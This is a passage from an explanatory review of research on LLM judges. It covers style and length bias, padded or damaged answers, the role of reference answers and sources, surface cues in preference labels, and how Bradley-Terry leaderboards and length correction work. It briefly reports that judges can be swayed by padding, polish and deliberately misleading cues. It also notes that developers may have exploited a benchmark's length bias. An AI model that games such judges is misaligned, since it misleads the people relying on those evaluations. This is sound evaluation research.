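- **Controls:** the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
- **Style only:** verbose, grand and visionary, overconfident, focused on novelty, or focused on applications.
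- **Substance:** a hollow version without real support, a flawed one with weak logic, and an enriched one with more information.
- **Mixtures:** hollow but visionary, flawed but confident, enriched but verbose, and one with three kinds of hype at once.

The judges scored 9,000 texts for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity in each of three settings: with no literature, with titles and abstracts from the same field, and with the 50 papers most relevant to the idea.

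The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how much a change of style moves the score:

SBI = average of |(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score appears in both brackets and cancels, which leaves

SBI = average of |styled score − paraphrase score|

If the plain version gets 6 and the styled version and the paraphrase both get 7, the index is 0. Because the index averages absolute differences, random variation also raises it. A judge whose scores randomly moved up or down by a point would appear biased even if its average score was the same for every style. Separating random variation from bias requires a baseline from repeated scoring of identical text.

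The other two measures are rates of correct ordering:

Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) = share of pairs in which the version with more substance gets the higher score

Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) = share of pairs in which a plain, substantial idea scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive wording

Both count ties as failures. If a judge chose the substantial idea in 60% of pairs, tied in 30% and chose the weak one in 10%, its AWR would be 0.60, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the judge had favored style in 40% of them.

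Across four general-purpose judges and the three settings, average SBI was 0.566, SRR was 0.504 and AWR was 0.554. Llama-3.1-8B, an old, small model, lowers these averages. Its average AWR was 0.12, while the other three judges averaged 0.70, with an SRR of 0.62. So most judges preferred substance to style in most pairs, even with ties counted against them, which the paper's title obscures.

Giving judges background papers didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V3.2's SRR fell from 0.76 without them to 0.40 with the most relevant ones, and its AWR fell from 0.75 to 0.42. With literature from the field, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an SBI of only 0.078, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. It almost never changed its verdict, which made it nearly useless as a judge.

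The edits also separate style from substance less cleanly than the formulas require. Two annotators checked samples of the stylistic edits and found the substance preserved in about 93% of pairs. The paper's breakdown of that check omits the hollow, flawed and enriched versions, which SRR and AWR depend on. Style affected clarity scores most, and a verbose rewrite may in fact be less clear. Overconfidence is a harder problem because it can be a matter of style or substance. SciStyleBench treats it as style, so a judge that marks it down gets a worse SBI. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* would count the same reaction as correct if the stronger wording went beyond the evidence.

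### Telling the judge about the style

Ji and colleagues also built SciStyleExtractor, a small model that processes an idea before the judge scores it. It names the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral wording, and writes an instruction telling the judge, for example, not to reward verbosity. The judge doesn't change. To train the extractor, the researchers ran a larger judge with ideal notes about the style, then adjusted the extractor until a judge using its notes gave similar scores.

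With the extractor, the three averages improved to 0.501, 0.759 and 0.899. The results by judge, averaged over the three settings, are less uniform.

| Judge | SBI, before → after | SRR, before → after | AWR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
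| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

The extractor made the two larger judges more sensitive to style. It did help them recognise substance, perhaps because the notes state whether an unusual feature is only stylistic, which is part of what the judge has to decide. When a general-purpose model wrote the notes instead, AWR was 0.853 but SBI rose to 0.999, a sign that judges were punishing whatever the notes mentioned. Simply prompting the judges to think about style barely helped, with an SBI of 0.581 and an AWR of 0.571. A test on styles absent from the extractor's training would show whether it has learned to recognise rhetoric in general or only the benchmark's own recipes.

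### Padding and damaged content in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) needs no human labels because it makes a good answer worse, so the original is the correct choice by construction. It deletes the last sentences, shuffles the sentences, alters numbers, removes names, or pads the answer with repeated sentences. Padding tests length against quality because the worse answer is longer, and altering numbers tests factual accuracy.

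The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a laptop. In each language, it compared ten original answers with edited versions of them. There were five kinds of edit, each made at two levels of severity and judged in both orders, for 200 verdicts per language. The paper doesn't report results for altered numbers separately, so the planned comparison of false facts with padding can't be made. But if the judge never called a tie, the overall accuracy and the padding results give a combined error rate for the four edits other than padding.

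| Language | Accuracy, all edits | Chose the padded answer | Wrong choice on the other four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 7.5% | 21% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 25.0% | 14% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 17.5% | 24% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 17.5% | 38% |

In every language but Hindi, the judge was more likely to accept damaged content than to prefer padding. The padding figures come from only 40 verdicts per language, so 7.5% is three mistakes and 25% is ten. Some edits may also have left the answer unchanged. An answer without digits has no number to alter, and the edit that removes names finds them by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. If the two versions were identical, the judge could only guess, and half of its guesses would count as errors.

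### Evidence against a general preference for style

Judges prefer some styles even when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of texts with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The right verdict was a tie in every pair, so a large score shows that formatting affects a judge's choice when content is equal, but doesn't measure how much correctness the judge would give up for formatting.

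Length has no consistent effect. When Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, Llama and both Gemini models preferred the long version, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one (−0.12). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench. The results may differ because MT-Bench answers vary in quality as well as length, so a judge can base its decision on more than length.

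Reward models, which developers train to output a score directly, can even be biased towards concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five reward models picked the correct solution to school mathematics problems more often when it was the concise one. For the largest Qwen-based model, accuracy was 84.9% when the correct solution was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how judges weigh errors against presentation. GPT-4o wrote 2,092 pairs of short answers to questions in medicine, law, science and other subjects. One answer in each pair contained a single planted fault: a fabricated fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing condition. The researchers polished both answers in one version of the pairs, and in another they padded only the faulty answer to twice its length. Seven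 judges compared every pair in both orders and were told to choose the more accurate, complete and reliable answer.

Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most parts of the test. To bring out differences between the judges, the researchers singled out 245 pairs that at least one judge had gotten wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on those pairs. In the last two columns, a judge gets credit only if it chose the correct answer in both the original and the altered version.

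| Judge | Fabricated fact | Both answers polished | Faulty answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2 | 73.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 36.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 15.9 | 10.6 |

Padding the faulty answer made little difference to the Claude and Gemini judges, but it lowered the scores of GPT-4o and especially Llama. The weakest judges score low partly because their own failures were used to select many of the pairs. Only the padding column tests a conflict between style and correctness, because polishing both answers creates none. Still, a judge that generally valued presentation above facts could not have done so well on the full set.

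These judges also detected overclaims that they would probably have missed if they had graded each answer separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the better-calibrated answer in 96% of the difficult overclaim pairs, many of which involved deleted hedges, but it reacted to only half of the strengthened claims in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The two results are not directly comparable, because the texts differ and guessing gives 50% in a paired test, but seeing both versions together plausibly explains much of the gap.

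Judges had more trouble with omissions. On a separate set of difficult pairs, built without regard to the judges' errors, accuracy on missing conditions ranged from 33% to 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, scored only 37% on these 30 pairs. All these percentages depend on which model wrote the errors, since judges scored up to 40 points lower on pairs generated by Claude than on those generated by GPT-4o. Accuracy also fell on JudgeBench-Pro, a set of pairs with deliberately added misleading cues. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 47 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11, so a judge that resists ordinary padding may still be misled by a deliberate attack.

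Standardizing the style of an answer doesn't always correct a judge's mistake. *RealMath-Eval* took 72 student solutions that a judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them. Current frontier models also miss errors even when the wording isn't especially attractive. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers and asked models to review them. GPT-5.5, the best single model, found 71, and Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning found 52. Together, the general-purpose models found 91, so other models caught most of the errors that any one of them missed.

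## Why judges let factual errors pass

An LLM judge may approve a false answer because it failed to detect the error, or because it detected the error but gave more weight to other qualities. The labels used to train and test judges can also contribute if they favor well-presented answers, and a judge that overlooks errors may then still look accurate. Giving the judge a reference answer helps it detect errors, but won't by itself change how much weight it gives them or which answers are labeled as better.

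### Grading questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge's own knowledge matters by comparing its grades with its ability to answer the same questions. They used the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and 160 harder ones on business and finance, which they wrote with experts. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each answer right or wrong, with a correct solution for reference. Five of the models also served as judges and were told to grade only correctness, so a wrong verdict can't be blamed on instructions to balance correctness against style.

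In the pairwise test, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. "Own" means the judge received its own answer to the question as a reference, and "human" means it received a reference that a person had written or corrected.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: none | Own | Human | Judge had answered wrongly: none | Own | Human |
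|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, most judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Those questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons, so the judges' lack of knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Giving the judge a human reference is a better test, because it changes what the judge knows while the questions and answers stay the same. On the questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, a human reference raised its agreement from 0.28 to 0.80. Merely having a reference in the prompt doesn't explain the gain, since in a separate comparison a reference from an unrelated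 question gave an agreement of 0.50, close to the 0.46 without any reference.

GPT-4o also appears to grade without fully using its abilities. On questions it had answered correctly, its agreement on pairs rose from 0.51 to 0.78 when the researchers put its own answer in the prompt, even though it could have worked out everything in that answer itself. All five judges improved on pairs when given their own answers, but the effect did not carry over to grading single answers, where GPT-4o rose only from 0.46 to 0.52 and Llama fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

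A wrong reference answer doesn't help a judge, whether the judge or someone else wrote it. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave a triangle's area as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. When the researchers deliberately supplied references with a wrong final answer, agreement fell to 0.21, far below the level without a reference, because judges rejected correct answers that didn't match. The correctness of the reference mattered more than who wrote it. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human ones once people had confirmed they were correct (0.61 and 0.69, not a significant difference).

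According to the paper's abstract, a weak judge with good references can beat a strong one with references written by a model. This holds for single answers, where Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own. On pairs of answers, GPT-4o did better, reaching 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

### Lenient and strict mistakes

A judge that lacks the correct answer may accept too many wrong answers or reject too many correct ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and reported that they were too lenient. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) emphasizes excessive strictness. The answers to its numerical questions about perovskite solar cells depend on statistics that a judge can't verify from memory. With the answer key,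 Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of correct ones, for a kappa of 0.982. Without the key, its kappa dropped to 0.557 and it rejected 30.7% of correct answers.

The judge must also have accepted some wrong answers. Only about a fifth of the answers were correct, so a kappa of 0.557 and a false-rejection rate of 30.7% imply that it accepted about 11% of the wrong ones. That is about 9 wrongly accepted and 6 wrongly rejected in every 100 answers. The judge erred on a larger share of the correct answers, but most of its mistakes were accepting wrong ones, because there were about four times as many of them.

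A weak judge can accept wrong answers even when it has an answer key. Qwen3-8B, given the key, accepted 17.0% of wrong answers, which raised the tested system's apparent accuracy from about 20% to 32.5%.

### Current judges on pairs with a correct answer

GPT-4o, one of the strongest judges in the 2025 experiment, now scores far below newer models. *JudgeBench* pairs answers that differ in objective correctness, so a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In tests from March and April 2026, *Reliability without Validity* measured accuracy of 66.7% for GPT-4o, 81.2% for GPT-5.4, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best judges now miss few errors on problems of this difficulty.

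The answers also get harder to grade, since developers most want to evaluate their newest models. A judge may then have no more knowledge than the model it grades and may make the same mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to pass incorrect answers they had written themselves, especially without a human-written reference answer.

Statistical correction can remove only part of this problem. A developer can have people check a small sample of answers and use the results to correct a large number of the judge's verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such method can reduce the number of checked answers needed to less than half of what an evaluation without a judge would need.

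### Giving the judge a source

A judge can't detect some errors without the material the answer was based on. A user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed this reply to a judge three times without the passages, and it found no error each time. With the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the price range. The reply was cautious and well written, and the judge couldn't have known from general knowledge what the passages contained.

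In a test by Kumar and colleagues, access to the source document affected judges' accuracy much more than the choice of judge did. They tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims to be checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

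A correct reference answer was a poor substitute for the source when many different answers could be right. On news summaries, a judge with only a reference summary scored 0.552, no better than a judge with neither the reference nor the original article. Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. The judge probably treated facts missing from the reference as errors, although a good summary may include different facts. References helped on questions with a single answer, as Krumdick and colleagues also found.

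Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Adding ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points, but a plausible wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A judge that searches for its own evidence would miss errors if it failed to find the best passage, and could mistake sound answers for false ones if it retrieved a misleading passage.

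Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its answers in response to a judge's complaints. In an instruction-following test where the judge saw the answers but not the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. It rose to 87% when the model was told only to revise, and to 90% when the model received an exact list of its failures. On question answering, revising in response to a judge that saw the question but not the source also made answers worse. A judge without the necessary information can therefore introduce errors into correct answers.

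The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, wrote down 83 numerical predictions before their experiments. Of the 81 they could test, 32 met the planned threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The measured effects of the source are large, but the predictions' record gives little support to the theory of regulation behind them.

### When the judge disbelieves the reference

Giving a judge the right answer helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones that contradicted the judges' own knowledge. Thirteen judges then graded two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The instructions defined an answer as correct if it agreed with the reference provided.

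The two main kinds of replacement were random and plausible. A random replacement came from another question with the same type of answer, so a question about the best goalkeeper might have a reference naming someone who never played football. A plausible replacement was a wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as a different famous goalkeeper. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions that was the hardest of the four datasets for most judges.

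| Judge | Random: original → replaced | Plausible: original → replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, without reasoning | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |

A judge that rejected both answers would score 50% after the replacement. One that ignored the reference and relied on its own correct answer would score 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the reference. Llama scored 36.2%, so it did this on some questions. When the researchers instead used replacements that matched the judge's own wrong answer, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. The judges could follow the procedure but seemed to apply it less reliably when the reference contradicted their own answers.

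These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges often followed wrong references. The kind of reference may explain the difference. Krumdick and colleagues used worked solutions that looked credible but contained a mistake, while many of the random replacements were absurd. Lee and colleagues also found that judges followed plausible replacements more often than random ones.

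Overruling an absurd reference is sensible if the aim is to find the truth. But when the reference is newer than the judge's training data, the judge may reject an up-to-date answer and accept an outdated one. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and report that more detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step prompting did not solve it. Newer models did better in their tests, however. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset, and reasoning removed most of Qwen's loss.

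### Telling a missed error from a discounted one

A researcher needs both the verdict and the judge's assessment of the claim to tell whether the judge missed the false tip in the pasta example or detected it but gave it little weight. The assessment can be a correctness score or the answer to a direct question, such as whether a spoonful of salt brings the boiling point back to 100 °C.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in which the better-written answer contains one false claim. In a separate conversation, the researcher asks whether each claim is true. These results are invented:

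| | Chose the false answer | Chose the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the claim as false | 10 | 45 |
| Did not recognise it | 30 | 15 |

The judge let 40 errors pass. It had missed 30 of them and discounted 10. The total can be written as

share of errors passed = (share missed × share of missed errors passed) + (share recognised × share of recognised errors passed)

which here is (0.45 × 0.67) + (0.55 × 0.18), or about 0.40. A reference answer would help by moving errors from the missed group to the recognised group. A greater weight on correctness would reduce the share of recognised errors that pass, but would do nothing for the rest.

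Both ways of finding out the judge's view can mislead. If the judge writes its correctness score alongside the verdict, the halo effect may raise that score to match a good overall impression, so an error the judge detected but discounted will look like one it missed. A direct question can make a missed error look discounted, because it prompts the judge to check a claim it may not have checked while grading. GPT-4o judged better when given its own correct answers, which suggests that a model can produce the right answer when asked and still not use it in a verdict. The researcher should also ask about true claims, to see whether the judge calls everything false.

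The judge's written reasons provide another check, though they may not reflect what caused the verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) grades judges on the reason they give for flagging a document, because a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason. Likewise, a judge that marks the salt answer down for wordiness hasn't caught the error.

The experiments by Krumdick and by Kumar are direct evidence that judges miss errors, because the judges were asked about correctness or errors and still failed to find the errors. The evidence that judges discount errors is less direct. *JudgeProfile* comes closest to testing this, because it collected comparisons on single attributes separately from the verdicts. It found a modest weight for factual accuracy, as we would expect if judges often discount errors, but the much larger weight it found for the correctness of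 the final answer is evidence against this.

The study's examples show both patterns. In the milk reminder example, nearly every judge thought the chatbot's false promise was the better-grounded answer, so they missed the problem. In another example, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All of them found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found A more insightful, yet they split 8 to 11 on which was better. The judges evidently gave specificity and insight different weights, but neither quality concerns a false claim.

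Judges that chose different winners often disagreed about factual accuracy too, which suggests that many disputes over facts begin with what the judges recognise rather than how they weigh it. The wording of the question may also matter, because the same judges agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer contained more hallucinations, although this seems nearly equivalent to asking about factual accuracy. But the analysis left out inconsistent answers, so agreement may be high because judges answered consistently about hallucinations mainly when the fabrication was obvious.

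### Surface cues in the labels

Developers often validate a judge by its agreement with the labels in a public dataset. This works poorly if a program can predict those labels without understanding the answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested this with simple predictors that saw only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting, character sequences and the number of hedging words. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels on pairs of answers, where guessing gives 50%.

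| Label set | Source of the labels | Correct, pairs | Kappa, pairs | Kappa, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| RewardBench | how the pair was built | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | how the pair was built | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | how the pair was built | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| HelpSteer2 | human ratings | – | – | 0.068 |

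The paper says the range of 55% to 67% covers five public sets, but one of them, HelpSteer2, rates single answers and has no result for pairs. The researchers also argue that the problem is hidden when predictors see one answer at a time and appears when they see pairs. The table doesn't support this, because the contrast comes from comparing kappa values for single answers with raw percentages for pairs. When both are measured by kappa, the results for pairs are higher than those for single answers on two sets and lower on two.

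The MT-Bench result is the most striking because its labels are human votes. People may have voted partly for length and polish. The better models may also have written longer, better-formatted answers, so surface features would predict the votes even of someone who cared only about content. The paper does not rule out either explanation.

Surface cues can remain after a benchmark's designers try to remove them. RewardBench limited the length of its preferred answers so that judges couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one. As a result, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, and a judge could score 59.7% by always choosing the shorter answer, without assessing correctness.

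RM-Bench had the weakest cues because it presents each pair of answers in several levels of style, so correct answers appear in both plain and elaborate forms. This works only if the whole set is used, and *JudgeProfile* did not use all of it.

To take such cues into account, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes a measure called validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

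If people agree with a set of labels at a kappa of 0.60 and the surface predictor reaches 0.35, the validation power is 0.25. A judge that scores 0.40 has shown little ability beyond reading surface features, even though 0.40 might look respectable by itself. On a set whose labels recorded how each text had been generated, the researchers' predictors got 99.6% of pairs right, so even a high score there would show almost nothing about whether a judge understood the texts.

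### What a judge learns from different labels

The choice of labels can determine which judges look good. *Reliability without Validity* tested the same 21 judges on MT-Bench's human votes and on JudgeBench's objectively correct answers. The percentages below leave out ties in the human votes.

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench | Agreement with JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
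| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |

Llama is less than one percentage point behind Gemini on MT-Bench but 30 points behind on JudgeBench. By kappa, it ranks 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who validated judges on MT-Bench alone might choose Llama for its low price and get a judge that is wrong about a third of the time when correctness determines which answer is better.

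This doesn't prove that MT-Bench rewards presentation. Human voters disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can score and brings good judges' scores closer together. Many MT-Bench questions also have no single correct answer. Still, agreement with MT-Bench votes is weak evidence that a judge can detect errors.

Style preferences differ between datasets. *JudgeProfile* found that the preferred answer tends to be the wordier one in the Nectar dataset and the less wordy one in PPE Best-of-K. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested predictors trained on one dataset against the labels of another. Only 2 of the 20 combinations had labels similar enough for the test, and kappa in those was 0.157 and 0.109, well below most of the results within a single dataset. A judge trained on one dataset may therefore learn a habit that conflicts with the labels in another. More preference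 data won't necessarily fix this unless the new labels separate correctness from presentation.

### When style is part of quality

A dataset that rewards style isn't necessarily faulty, because people have good reasons to prefer clear and considerate writing. Whether a judge should react to a change of style depends on the criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* gives the example of a switch from formal to informal language, which shouldn't affect an accuracy score but may properly affect a tone score. When a user asks for help understanding something, the clearer of two equally correct answers is better. In a birthday poem, style may be most of what the user wants.

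*JudgeProfile* distinguishes claims that outside evidence can settle from questions on which reasonable judges may differ, such as whether an answer is interesting or detailed enough. Preferring a warm answer is therefore legitimate as long as the warmth isn't taken as evidence that the answer is true. A user may reasonably prefer a friendly explanation with a trivial error in a date to a hostile one without it, but that preference would be indefensible if the error were in the dose of a medicine.

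This defence of style also fails when developers use the votes to train or select a judge of factual accuracy, because a vote for the more pleasant answer is a valid record only of what the voter enjoyed. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting labels for correctness alone, but even that was difficult. The analysts had a correct solution and instructions to fail any answer that contained a mistake, yet all three agreed in only 54% of cases. Voters who have no such solution and are asked which answer is better overall will probably miss more errors.

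## From single verdicts to model rankings

A leaderboard turns hundreds of verdicts into one number per model. The number is much steadier than any single verdict, but it doesn't show which qualities led to the wins. Statistical corrections can remove some effects of style, and tests with known answers can show whether higher-ranked models are more accurate.

### From labels to a win rate

Arena-Hard-Auto first converts the judge's five labels into wins and losses. According to *When Judgment Becomes Noise* by Feuer and colleagues, a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. The benchmark then fits a Bradley-Terry model:

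probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

The software looks for the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Only differences in strength matter, so the baseline's strength can be set to 0. The formula then converts each model's strength into a win rate against the baseline.

Suppose a judge compares a model with the baseline ten times, and a tie counts as half a win for each side:

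| Verdict | Number | Weighted wins | Weighted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model much better | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Model slightly better | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tie | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Baseline slightly better | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Baseline much better | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

The fitted strength is the natural logarithm of 9.5 ÷ 6.5, or 0.38, which the formula converts to a win rate of 59%. Dividing 9.5 by the total of 16 gives the same result, because the Bradley-Terry fit returns each model's weighted share of wins when every comparison involves the baseline. On Chatbot Arena, models face different opponents and a win over a strong one should count for more, so the fit must also account for opponents' strength.

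Counting strong verdicts three times can change which model ranks higher. A model that narrowly wins seven comparisons and badly loses three gets 7 ÷ 16, or 44%, and finishes below the baseline. If a judge reserves its strongest verdicts for an unpleasant tone, tone will affect the ranking more than it would if every verdict counted equally.

To estimate the uncertainty, Li and colleagues resampled the judgments 100 times and recalculated the scores. They call two models separable if their 95% intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models in 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs and MT-Bench only 22.6%. High separability is useful for comparing similar models, but a judge that consistently rewarded long answers could also separate models well.

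### What one number leaves out

Suppose a judge weights correctness at 0.5 and style at 1.5, as in the earlier logistic example. Model P beats the baseline by one point on correctness and matches it on style, while Model Q matches it on correctness and beats it by a third of a point on style. The weighted sum is 0.5 for both, so both win about 62% of their comparisons with the baseline and rank equally on the leaderboard. The Bradley-Terry model has one strength per competitor and no term for the reason behind a win, so nobody could tell from the scores that P won on correctness and Q on style.

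A single strength for each model also implies a result for pairs of models that were never compared. If P wins 62% against the baseline and Q wins 55%, the formula predicts that P would beat Q about 57% of the time. P might still lose to Q if the judge weighed different qualities when comparing the two directly. Arena-Hard can't detect this because it compares each model only with the baseline.

### How much averaging explains

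GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation in final scores but only about 70% of the variation in single verdicts. Averaging alone could produce a gap of this size. Feuer and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley-Terry step, which they say forces the results into a consistent order and hides the judge's incoherence, but when every model is compared with the same baseline, there are no inconsistent cycles to hide.

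Suppose single verdicts have a variance of 1. The criteria explain 0.70 of it, including 0.20 (an invented figure) that comes from differences between the models' average scores. Averaging 1,000 independent verdicts per model shrinks the unexplained 0.30 to 0.0003 but leaves the 0.20 unchanged. The criteria then explain 0.20 ÷ 0.2003, or 99.85%, of the variance in the averages. If the two verdicts on each prompt always shared the same error, there would be only 500 independent verdicts, and the share would be 99.7%. If the criteria explained only 10% of the variance in single verdicts, and half of that came from differences between models, they would still explain about 98% after averaging 1,000 independent verdicts.

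The small number of models also raises the fit. GPT-4o-mini judged twelve models, including the baseline, and five criteria unrelated to the verdict would still explain 45% of the variation among twelve scores on average. When Feuer and colleagues added squares and products of the criteria, the fit inevitably rose to 100%, because an equation with twenty terms can pass exactly through twelve points.

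Averaging reduces only errors that vary from verdict to verdict. If a judge favours one model's tone on every prompt, averaging leaves that preference in the ranking, and resampling the same judgments won't reveal it. The confidence intervals on a leaderboard therefore account for chance but not for this kind of consistent bias. Anyone who uses single verdicts as training labels gets both the bias and the random errors that averaging would have reduced.

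### Removing the effect of length

One remedy is to estimate how much a feature such as length contributes to the verdicts and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this equation to the judge's preferences:

log odds that the judge prefers the model = model term + length term + instruction term

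length term = length weight × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

The model term represents general quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The tanh function flattens for large values, so an extra 100 words matters less when an answer is already much longer than the other answer. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

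They tested the correction by asking models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers.

| Model | Original: concise → detailed | Corrected: concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.9 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 23.0 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 23.2 | 21.6 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 18.2 → 30.3 |

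The correction cut the effect of a one-line instruction on GPT-4 Turbo's score from 41 points to 10. It worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when it gave detailed answers, perhaps because those answers really were more useful.

The ranking changed too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, and Claude 3 Opus rose five. Open models trained on human preferences fell the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though this improvement might be due to chance (p = 0.07).

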